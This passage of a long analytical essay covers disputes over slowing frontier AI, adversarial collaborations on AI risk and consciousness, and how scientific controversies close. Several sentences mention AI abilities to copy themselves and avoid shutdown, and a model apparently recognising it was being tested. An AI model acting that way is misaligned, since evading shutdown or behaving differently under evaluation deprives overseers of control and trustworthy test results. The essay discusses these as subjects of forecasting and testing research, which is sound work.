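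These are good reasons to exempt small developers from the law, and Amodei's outline is about frontier companies. But the exemption may be hard to maintain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. Extending the law to those models would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

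Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had raised a different concern in September. He agreed that commercial competition was dangerous and that regulation could help, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front, and the first essay promised time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

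The waiting period could instead help competitors catch up with the leading lab. That lab would have to wait two or three months before using its best model in its research, while a competitor with a weaker model might be free to use its own immediately. The effect depends largely on how lawmakers define a model with "significantly greater capabilities".

Two other parts of the plan fit poorly with a simple attempt at regulatory capture. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he says that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points. A company that only wanted to protect itself would have asked for a federal law that blocked stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

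Anthropic has accepted real but small costs. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the promises to slow down worried some customers. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors evidently did not expect serious damage to the business, although other factors may have affected the share price, including the discoveries in cryptography that Anthropic announced that day.

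Häggström was almost speechless at how short the 14-day wait was. Even if it took six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous stage, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Both a sincere company and one that wanted credit for doing very little might begin with a small experiment, so a rule that let a competitor overtake Anthropic would be a better test of its motives. The opponents of a slowdown also have interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI.

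### An alliance between rivals

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic, but some of his competitors asked for similar limits on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's. Labs would have to prove their safeguards worked before passing each limit. Hassabis endorsed a call from Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

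Amodei and Altman now agree that competition makes caution difficult, and both want companies to demonstrate safety before they go further. This goes beyond the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which contained no specific demands of the companies whose leaders signed it.

The executives have not agreed on one set of rules or on who should enforce them. They still compete for customers and investors, and people at their companies have funded opposing sides in elections. Musk was in court trying to remove Altman from OpenAI four months before they both supported Amodei's essay. The executives are therefore better described as temporary allies than as a merged faction. Their alliance may end with the first draft law that would cost one of them more than the others.

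The companies are also divided internally. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that leading researchers were behind a rebellion at the labs. According to VandeHei and Allen, by late November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that staff also accused managers of caring more about winning the race than about safety. These employees may now agree more with the pause campaigners than with their own chief executives about whether to stop.

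By early December Congress had passed no law in response to either essay. On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline limits how fast a company can develop its next model.

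## Joint projects meant to settle expert disagreement

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about facts, such as how much safety research an extra year or two would allow. Opponents in a dispute like this can try to settle it through an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which they agree beforehand on what evidence would count. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, organised one on AI risk. Neuroscientists ran a much larger one on theories of consciousness.

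### How an adversarial collaboration works

Scientific opponents usually argue by publishing. One team reports a result, a rival criticises it and the first team replies. Each team designs its own experiments, so it can choose the ones most likely to favour it. Clark (2022) lists studies suggesting that scientists' prior beliefs and political leanings affect how they judge their own and their peers' research. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents instead take five steps together:

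1. They choose the participants, who should hold the opposing views sincerely but be willing to learn from each other. A neutral arbiter whom both sides trust can settle quarrels about design.
2. They agree on the question. Some disputes end here, when the two sides discover that they were using one word for different things.
3. They look for a crux, a question whose answer would change minds.
4. They fix their predictions, writing down what each side expects and which results would count against it before anyone sees the data.
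5. They report together, having promised to publish whichever side the results favour. The report can include the points on which they still disagree.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of 29 participants in 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found them harder than ordinary research, often because they had to argue about each method before using it. Finding a crux can also lead to a poor compromise. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from a collaboration on consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern something peripheral to all of them.

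### Sceptics and people concerned about AI risk

The AI project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a report on it in 2024. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises that report. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended them. Neither group was a representative sample of AI researchers.

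The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median answers. An existential catastrophe here means roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
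| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work | 88% | 90% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The concerned group's final estimate of the risk by 2100 was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The drop in its median from 25% to 20% is weak evidence of persuasion, because a few people can move the median of 11 answers and many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused the changes in their estimates.

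Both groups expected very capable AI this century and thought it might eventually do terrible harm. They disagreed about how soon that could happen, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

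The Forecasting Research Institute thought the groups understood each other, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader, commenting on the institute's summary, pointed out that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first claim on that group's own list. The missing claim was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

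Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a long argument because they have no precedent to cite. Someone replied that this was probably true, but that an argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people chosen for their record of good predictions, especially as the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds. That record is a reason to take their doubts seriously, but they earned it on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

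### How much a crux would narrow the gap

Suppose a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1% (both figures are invented). They consider whether independent testers will find, by 2030, an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 60% | 10% | |
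| Risk after a yes | 22% | 5.5% | 16.5 points |
| Risk after a no | 17% | 0.5% | 16.5 points |

Each person's figures have to be consistent, which means that today's estimate must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by the chance of each answer:

concerned person: 0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 17% = 20%

sceptic: 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%

A yes would raise the sceptic's estimate more than the concerned person's, and a no would lower the concerned person's estimate more than the sceptic's. Either answer would shrink the gap between them by 2.5 of its 19 points, so this crux would close about 13% of the disagreement. If the size of the remaining gap depended on the answer, they would agree on the chance of a yes and use it to weight the average of the two possible gaps.

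The gap shrinks only because the two people expect different answers. If both assigned the same probability to a yes, the expected gap after the answer could not be smaller than today's, however much the answer mattered to them. A good crux is therefore a question that matters to both sides and whose answer they predict differently. Such questions are scarce when people disagree about 2100 but have similar expectations for the next few years.

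A separate measure, the value of information, describes how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their estimate. The study's published code, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, includes the example of Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. Eve thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but would still say 3% after such an attack. The question therefore has a value of zero for Eve.

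The real cruxes were expected to narrow the disagreement less than the invented one. For the median pair of participants, one of the best was expected to close 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. Among the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities such as self-copying and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would shift their views, while several more years without one would have reassured the concerned group. AI's near-term effect on the economy, which people argue about constantly, was not a strong crux.

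The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A discovery that changed one group's views might therefore not change the other's. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That can be sensible, since peers may have noticed something, but if all the members of a group wait for one another, they may never change their views.

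### How the earlier forecasts turned out

The project followed a larger forecasting tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The rules encouraged them to be accurate and to give reasons that improved others' forecasts. The experts came from several fields, including AI. They and the superforecasters disagreed widely about the main dangers to humanity.

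By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. On AI, though, both had expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models went on to reach:

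| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

On all three tests, the experts gave the actual result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. These results provide less evidence than three independent tests would, because all three depended on how fast language models improved. They still weaken the case for trusting superforecasters over experts on the speed of AI progress. They are much less informative about extinction, since AI could improve quickly and still remain under control.

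### A test of two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists had many theories of consciousness and few ways to rule any out. A 2021 survey counted 29, according to Zimmer (2025) in the *New York Times*. "We are not incentivized to kill our own ideas," he was told by Lucia Melloni, one of the leaders of a joint project to test such theories. She and others began planning the test in 2018, and the group became known as the Cogitate Consortium.

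They chose two theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it to many other areas. Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a single whole. Tononi's group thinks the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

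Supporters of both theories approved the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing, and neutral laboratories collected and analysed the data. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

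| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the picture? | Predicted: the front holds it. Found for the type of picture, but hardly at all for the direction it faced. | Predicted: the back holds the most, and the front adds nothing. Found. |
| What happens while the picture stays in view? | Predicted: a burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears. Only the first found. | Predicted: activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. Found, though not for the direction it faced. |
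| Which areas become synchronised? | Predicted: the front briefly, with areas that recognise types of picture. Not found reliably with the agreed measure, but found with another. | Predicted: those areas with early visual areas, for as long as the picture lasts. Not found. |

The missing second burst was the most serious failure for workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the predicted pair of bursts, although many responded strongly when a picture appeared. Ten electrodes elsewhere did show the pattern, so the method could detect it. The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony, but this result is less certain because only 12 electrodes in that analysis were in early visual areas. The theory's success on duration was also modest, since 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long a picture lasted.

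Ferrante and colleagues declared no winner. They published the two sides' own interpretations alongside the results and left readers to weigh them.

### The pseudoscience letter

Melloni presented the results at a conference in June 2023, and the consortium submitted them to *Nature*. One referee, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, objected that the researchers had not specified carefully enough where in the brain they would test each prediction. He posted his review online in August and then helped write an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. The letter appeared on 15 September with 124 signatures, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*.

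The signers objected that the theory implies even plants might be slightly conscious, and that the experiment had not tested the theory's central claims. They said they had a duty to protect the public from misinformation. Tononi and his colleagues answered that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, by Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, treats the attack as a sign of crisis in the dominant approach, which explains consciousness by the computations a brain performs.

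The complaint about the experiment was partly right. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested claims about brain areas, which a theorist could revise while keeping the core. Other theories also make some of the same predictions. But these points apply to workspace theory as well, and they don't justify calling Tononi's theory "pseudoscience". Its odd implication about plants doesn't refute it either. Tononi's side had agreed to a public test that the theory could fail, and the theory did fail part of that test.

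The letter was boundary work in Gieryn's sense, since it tried to move a competitor outside science. Lau had something to gain because he has his own theory of consciousness, but his technical objections have to be judged separately. The episode also shows a limit of the method, since an agreement between two groups does not bind anyone else in the field.

### Why a failed prediction may not settle the matter

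Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, called the underlying difficulty the experimenters' regress. People trust a result only if the test was sound, but when nobody knows the right answer, they often judge the test by its result. His best-known example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who reported around 1970 that he had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. It was hard to tell whose detectors were faulty without knowing whether there were waves to detect.

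Workspace theory predicted a second burst that did not appear, which raised a similar question. In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) had predicted a burst when a picture disappears "if this offset is consciously detected". Supporters could therefore say that participants hadn't noticed the pictures disappear. Supporters did not invent this condition after the failure, but without an independent measure of what participants noticed, they can use it to excuse the failed prediction.

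The second burst matters less in the next test, on monkeys and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories*, write that workspace theory now has only a "weak theoretical commitment" to the second burst and can pass without it. The theory's account of the time between bursts has also changed. In 2023, activity could return to its normal level while a picture stayed in view, but the new protocol predicts that the workspace will actively maintain the information. To pass, integrated information theory still needs the lasting synchrony that was not found in people.

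The animals might not notice when a stimulus ends. To allow for this, Gibbons and colleagues plan to look for the second burst only in the stronger brain responses if the responses at that moment fall into a weak and a strong group. This comes close to the regress, because they would be using the strength of the response to choose which trials fairly test whether the response is strong.

Collins's argument doesn't excuse every failure. The electrodes that responded when pictures appeared are evidence that the equipment worked, whatever happened when the pictures disappeared. The remaining doubt is about what people noticed, and experimenters could ask them.

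Tests of AI can also fail to settle a disagreement, because each side can explain away results it dislikes. If testers find no dangerous abilities by 2030, a concerned person can say that the models recognised they were being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did at Anthropic. If testers find some, a sceptic can call the test artificial. The two sides could reduce this problem by first giving the testers a model with a known fault that is hidden from them, and agreeing to trust the testers' later results only if they find the fault.

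### What the projects achieved

Complete conversions seem to be rare. Of the participants Isch and colleagues surveyed, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. No one thought the results had favoured their opponent's side more than their own. Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would join such a project again, nine of them only in the right circumstances, and most rated the work above their other research. All the respondents came from projects that finished or nearly did, so the survey probably missed people with worse experiences.

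Some participants became more sceptical of published research after seeing how easily a team could design an experiment to support its own argument. The consciousness project gave outsiders a shared set of results that any theory now has to explain. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Zimmer that the most anyone can hope for from such a project is that "other people may change their minds". Lau doubted that the consciousness project had changed anything.

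The AI project made the disagreement more precise, though it couldn't establish which research deserves money. Many of the sceptics found their own estimates of the risk worryingly high, which might have surprised an outsider who assumed they considered powerful AI impossible or harmless. The groups differed far more about this century than about the next thousand years. Their forecasts are now fixed, and most of their short-term questions will have answers by 2030, when anyone can check which group understood the intervening years better.

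## How the conflicts compare and how such conflicts end

Few people changed their minds in the joint projects or in the other eight conflicts. When one side won, it was often because it controlled something the other side needed, such as money, computers, staff or the power to sign a law.

| Case | What was contested | Who held the decisive resource | Who judged the outcome | How it ended or stands |
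|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI and neural networks | How to build an intelligent machine | ARPA, which had the money for research and computers | Researchers and their funders | Neural networks lost by 1970, revived in the 1980s and dominated after 2012 |
| Schools of biological classification | What a classification is for | No single group | Other systematists | Most adopted the cladists' rule for recognising relatives, but still disagree over statistics |
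| AI ethics and AI safety | Which harms come first | Foundations, companies and governments | Nobody with authority over both fields | Two partly separate fields |
| Control of OpenAI | Who has final authority | Employees, and Microsoft with its jobs and computers | Directors, staff and investors, later a court | Altman stayed, and several opponents founded competitors |
| Alignment research | Which work gets money and people | A few donors and the labs | Grantmakers, employers and researchers | Agent foundations shrank, and interpretability changed course |
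| Pause campaigners and safety researchers who work with labs | Whether to help companies build advanced AI | The labs, which control the models | Each group's recruits and donors | Unresolved |
| AI laws and elections | How strict the rules are and who makes them | Governors and Congress | Legislators and voters | Two state disclosure laws but no federal law |
| Slowing AI development | How fast to go and who decides | The labs, unless a government overrules them | Executives, investors and officials | Voluntary promises |
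| Joint projects | AI risk and theories of consciousness | The participants, who had to accept the rules | Participants and readers | Clearer disagreements, few conversions |

### Who judged the outcome

Fellow researchers mainly decided the two older disputes. Systematists chose their own methods and graduate students chose which group to join, so the result emerged from many individual decisions over many years. Nobody had the authority to declare the argument over. This made the disputes slow, but it let the losers return when they had something new to show, as neural network researchers did in the 1980s. Outsiders still influenced the result, since ARPA's grants helped determine who had a computer.

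Boards, investors, courts and voters can decide much faster. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and agreed to his return within five days, and the jury in Musk's lawsuit took less than two hours. But they often decide a different question from the one the factions dispute. The jury, for example, ruled only on whether Musk had sued in time, and Manhattan Democrats chose between two main candidates who had both sponsored the RAISE Act. A faction that wins such a decision gains power, but its win is little evidence that it is right about AI.

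The judges also have different reasons to be careful than scientists do. In Hull's theory, scientists check their rivals' work because they may have to rely on it. A juror or voter will probably never use a result from alignment research, and may never learn whether a decision was wise. Investors lose money when they are wrong, but they are judging a company's future profits, which can rise while its products become more dangerous.

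Researchers shouldn't decide everything, however. Whether people should accept some risk of catastrophe in return for faster medical progress is partly a question of values, and experts have no special right to answer it for everyone else. They also disagree among themselves. According to *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, divisions among experts and among the public often drive a controversy more than any gap between the two groups. The AI conflicts fit this description. Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon signed the same call for a ban on superintelligence, while Mark Zuckerberg rejected the coordination that his chief scientist had asked the government to prepare for.

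### Five kinds of closure, and segmentation

For their 1987 collection *Scientific controversies*, Engelhardt and Caplan asked scholars from the sciences and humanities how disputes end and how they might end better. In his chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, Tom Beauchamp points out that the ordinary word "closure" covers both resolving a dispute and merely stopping it. He examines five senses of the word, in which a dispute closes through sound argument, consensus, procedure, negotiation or loss of interest.

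A dispute ends by sound argument when one side shows that it is right. In the nine cases this happened mostly on narrow questions. Nobody now doubts Minsky and Papert's theorem about parity, or Felsenstein's proof that parsimony can favour the wrong tree, but people kept arguing about what each result meant for a whole research programme. Experiments can also settle a narrow question. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course after sparse autoencoders did badly on practical tasks.

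Consensus means that the people involved agree, whether or not they are right. Around 1970, most AI researchers wrongly agreed that neural networks were a dead end. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, the philosopher Boaz Miller asks when agreement among experts is good evidence. He wants the experts to mean the same thing by their terms, to rely on several kinds of evidence and to come from varied backgrounds. He imagines that every study of passive smoking finds no link with lung cancer, but that tobacco companies paid for all of them. Even if the studies used excellent and varied methods, their conclusion could easily be false. By this standard, agreement among a lab's employees that its model is safe would be weak evidence. So would agreement that AI is dangerous among people whose training the same few donors had funded. Agreement between those two groups would be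 much stronger evidence.

A procedure ends an argument by giving someone the authority to decide. Newsom's veto stopped SB 1047 whether or not his reasons were good. But a procedure works only if people comply with the result. OpenAI's directors learned that a valid vote did not give them the power to make staff stay.

Negotiation produces a settlement that each side can accept even if neither thinks it ideal. Altman's return to OpenAI and the final text of the RAISE Act were both negotiated settlements. Such agreements can come quickly because nobody has to admit being wrong. But they leave the original disagreement in place, so they can soon break down if one side becomes stronger.

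Some disputes end because people lose interest and work on something else. Widrow turned from neural networks to antennas, and most new alignment researchers never took up agent foundations. People may have good reasons for this, but the original question is still unanswered. A better method or a new source of money can revive interest in it, as back-propagation did for neural networks.

In segmentation, unlike loss of interest, both sides carry on in separate places. The cladists founded a society and a journal, OpenAI's dissenters founded companies, and AI ethics and AI safety researchers have largely separate networks. This can be a healthy way to try several approaches at once, but it also lets each group ignore inconvenient evidence. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* looked at reviews of whether fat-controlled diets help people who already have heart disease. The reviewers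 seem to have disagreed because they selected different studies, rather than because they interpreted the same studies differently. Research on dietary salt was similarly divided between work that supported the advice to eat less and work that contradicted it. If AI ethics and AI safety researchers read only their own conferences' papers, they could likewise disagree for years without discussing the same evidence.

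### Recombinant DNA

People who want AI companies to restrain themselves often point to recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned him that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

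In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. Researchers generally complied, though no law required them to.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. Some disliked any restriction, and lawyers warned that participants might be liable if someone got hurt. The participants agreed to let most work resume, with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed, but to keep the most dangerous experiments on hold. Researchers would use safer laboratories for riskier work, and bacteria weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside the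 laboratory.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It could enforce them by withdrawing grants. Over the next few years, researchers found that the standard laboratory bacterium survived poorly in the human gut, and other tests also suggested the danger was smaller than feared. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few or no special precautions. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none.

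This procedure closed the dispute well in that it gave scientists time to collect evidence and then changed the rules to match. It was less satisfactory as a public decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. Laboratory technicians and people living nearby had little say. The organisers of Asilomar also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, and people had to return to both subjects later.

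Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to fill part of this gap. In 1976 its council halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the risks. The residents then let the work go ahead with some extra precautions. The episode counts against the assumption that ordinary people would have banned the research, though one city can't show how the public would have decided elsewhere.

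From 1977, the NIH also held conferences where expert panels tried to agree on disputed medical treatments. In *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, Markle and Chubin (1987) studied the conference on liver transplants and concluded that such meetings served "to contain rather than to resolve controversy". They compared the public part to theatre, with politics going on backstage. The same criticism could apply to an AI accord that led to a ceremony with the president but did not settle who may stop a training run.

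The guidelines also worked because American biologists depended heavily on one public funder, the NIH, which could threaten to stop funding them. Frontier AI labs get their money from investors and customers, so a government needs a law or some other leverage over them. The NIH had the same weakness with private biotechnology companies, which its guidelines did not bind, although many followed them voluntarily. But that industry was tiny in 1975, and a biologist who waited a year was not putting hundreds of billions of dollars in company value at risk.

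### Fields that lose a leading scientist

Max Planck thought new ideas win when their opponents die. Hull and his colleagues found that a scientist's age explained little about who accepted evolution. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) instead examined what happens to a field after a leader dies.

Azoulay and his colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists, most of them American, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used software to group papers by the words and subject labels attached to them, without using citations or shared authors. This gave 3,076 small subfields in which the dead scientists had been active. For comparison, they used 31,142 similar subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive. They then compared the change in publication after each death with the change in matching subfields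 over the same years, so that a general boom in biology would not distort the result.

Papers by the dead scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7%. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had accounted for about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, the changes work out roughly as follows:

collaborators: 11 × 20.7% ≈ 2 fewer papers

others: 89 × 8.6% ≈ 8 more papers

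The net gain is about five papers. Azoulay and colleagues directly estimated the increase at 5.2%, but that figure is uncertain enough that there may have been no overall increase. The change in who was publishing is much clearer, and it grew over the following years.

Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and few came from the dead scientist's established competitors. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but cited more recent research and relied less on the dead scientist's work. Many of their papers were important, at least by citations. The number among the most cited 1% of all papers rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not clearly change. The newcomers rarely overturned the subfield's accepted ideas. They did not publish more in total, because they spent less time on their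 earlier topics.

Only three of the 452 leading scientists had served on an NIH funding panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals, so few were in a position to reject outsiders' grant applications or papers. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders mostly stayed away because they did not want to challenge someone so eminent. The increase was larger after the deaths of more highly cited scientists. It was smaller, and may have disappeared, where more of a leader's collaborators sat on funding panels. These last comparisons are only correlations, since subfields with powerful collaborators may differ in other ways too.

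For AI, this is a reason to look for influence even where nobody is abusing it. A student may avoid a question because a famous researcher or a major donor seems to have settled it. Alignment research depends on a small number of funders, and many of their staff and grantees know each other, so newcomers with different ideas could be discouraged even if nobody turns them down. Prizes for criticism, like the one Open Philanthropy offered, may help a little, but grants from people outside the usual circle would probably help more.

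The revival of neural networks fits part of the pattern, since psychologists and physicists brought many of the new ideas. It also shows that a field can change while its critics are still alive, since Minsky was still objecting in 1988. Rosenblatt's death in 1971 did not bring a rush of newcomers, but money and students were already leaving his field by then.

The comparison is weaker for frontier labs. When Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei left OpenAI, they became its competitors and took valuable knowledge with them. Azoulay and colleagues also expect insiders to take over more often in fields that need expensive equipment, because insiders control access to it. Training large models fits that description, though a student can study a small public model cheaply. The researchers could not reliably identify scientists who worked for companies, and their study does not show whether the same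 pattern holds in industrial research.

### Measuring agreement through citations

*Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* notes that few studies have tried to measure disagreement, partly because it is hard to define. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a method that doesn't require an expert to read the papers. They treated each paper as a point in a network and each citation as a link. If researchers form rival groups, most citations should be to papers from the same group. As the researchers come to agree, citations should become less concentrated within groups.

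Modularity measures how strongly a network divides into groups. It is the share of links that fall inside the groups, minus the share that would be expected to do so by chance:

Q = (L₁/L − (D₁/2L)²) + (L₂/L − (D₂/2L)²) + …

Here L is the number of links in the whole network, L₁ is the number inside the first group, and D₁ is the number of link ends attached to that group's points. Every link has two ends, so there are 2L ends in all.

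Suppose three papers are all linked to one another, forming a triangle, and three other papers form a second triangle. The table compares a network where one link joins the triangles with a network where three links join them, each connecting a different paper in one triangle to a different paper in the other.

| | One joining link | Three joining links |
|---|---|---|
| All links | 7 | 9 |
| Links inside the triangles | 6 | 6 |
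| Share inside | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Share expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Modularity | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Each triangle has half of the link ends in both networks, so half the links would be expected to fall inside the triangles by chance (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5). The two extra links cut the modularity by more than half, although the links inside the triangles are unchanged.

Shwed and Bearman calculated modularity for successive periods and adjusted it for the number of papers, because the measure depends on a network's size. They took a lasting fall in modularity to a low level as a sign of consensus. They tried this method on six claims that scientists now accept, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't, and on two that were publicly disputed at the time, one about mobile phones and cancer and the other about vaccines and autism.

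*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) summarises three patterns found in scientific debates. Research on climate change followed a "spiral", in which scientists settled a question quickly and used the answer to ask new ones. Research on smoking in the 1950s was "cyclical" and kept returning to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism was "flat", because scientists had to keep answering irrelevant criticism from outside. Smoking research was also surprisingly divided in the 1970s. A project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, attributes this division, based on interviews, to scientists who were trying to develop a safer cigarette.

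The method can help outsiders, such as courts, who need to know what researchers think. In 2013, when the US Supreme Court was considering same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about whether having same-sex parents harmed children. To check, adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, analysed more than 19,000 publications. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply over the next ten years and stayed low. Because their search had also picked up irrelevant work, such as studies of same-sex twins, they repeated the analysis on three smaller sets of papers connected to briefs submitted to the court and a medical statement. Modularity fell somewhat later in these sets but followed the same pattern.

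Modularity can show that researchers agree, but not what they agree on, so adams and Light had to read the most cited papers. They found a consensus that the children fared no differently from others. A court could have used this factual finding, but it would still have had to decide what the constitution required.

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, criticised the method because some citations are hostile, and counting even a small share of them as negative changes the groups considerably. They also thought many of the groups were specialised subfields that had no disagreement with one another. Shwed and Bearman replied that somebody would have to judge which citations were hostile, and the method was meant to avoid such judgments. That is a fair defence of their aim, but it doesn't explain how to distinguish groups that disagree from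 groups that work on different topics.

In HIV and AIDS research, for example, *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity in two journals generally rose between 1988 and 2008, which suggests that the researchers were separating into communities. But modularity dropped sharply in the late 1990s, around the time the journals began labelling papers by discipline, and the labels seem unlikely to have resolved any scientific disagreement. Modularity can also mislead because, as *Modularity maximization considered harmful* explains, software that searches for the best possible grouping will often find groups even in a random network.

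Anyone applying the method to AI would therefore have to choose the question carefully. A network of all papers on AI ethics and safety would probably look divided, mainly because the two fields study different things. A search for papers on a narrower question, such as whether sparse autoencoders reveal a model's real concepts, would come closer to measuring a dispute. Even then, low modularity would not meet Miller's standard for a trustworthy consensus if the researchers shared the same employers and donors.

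### How AI differs from the older sciences

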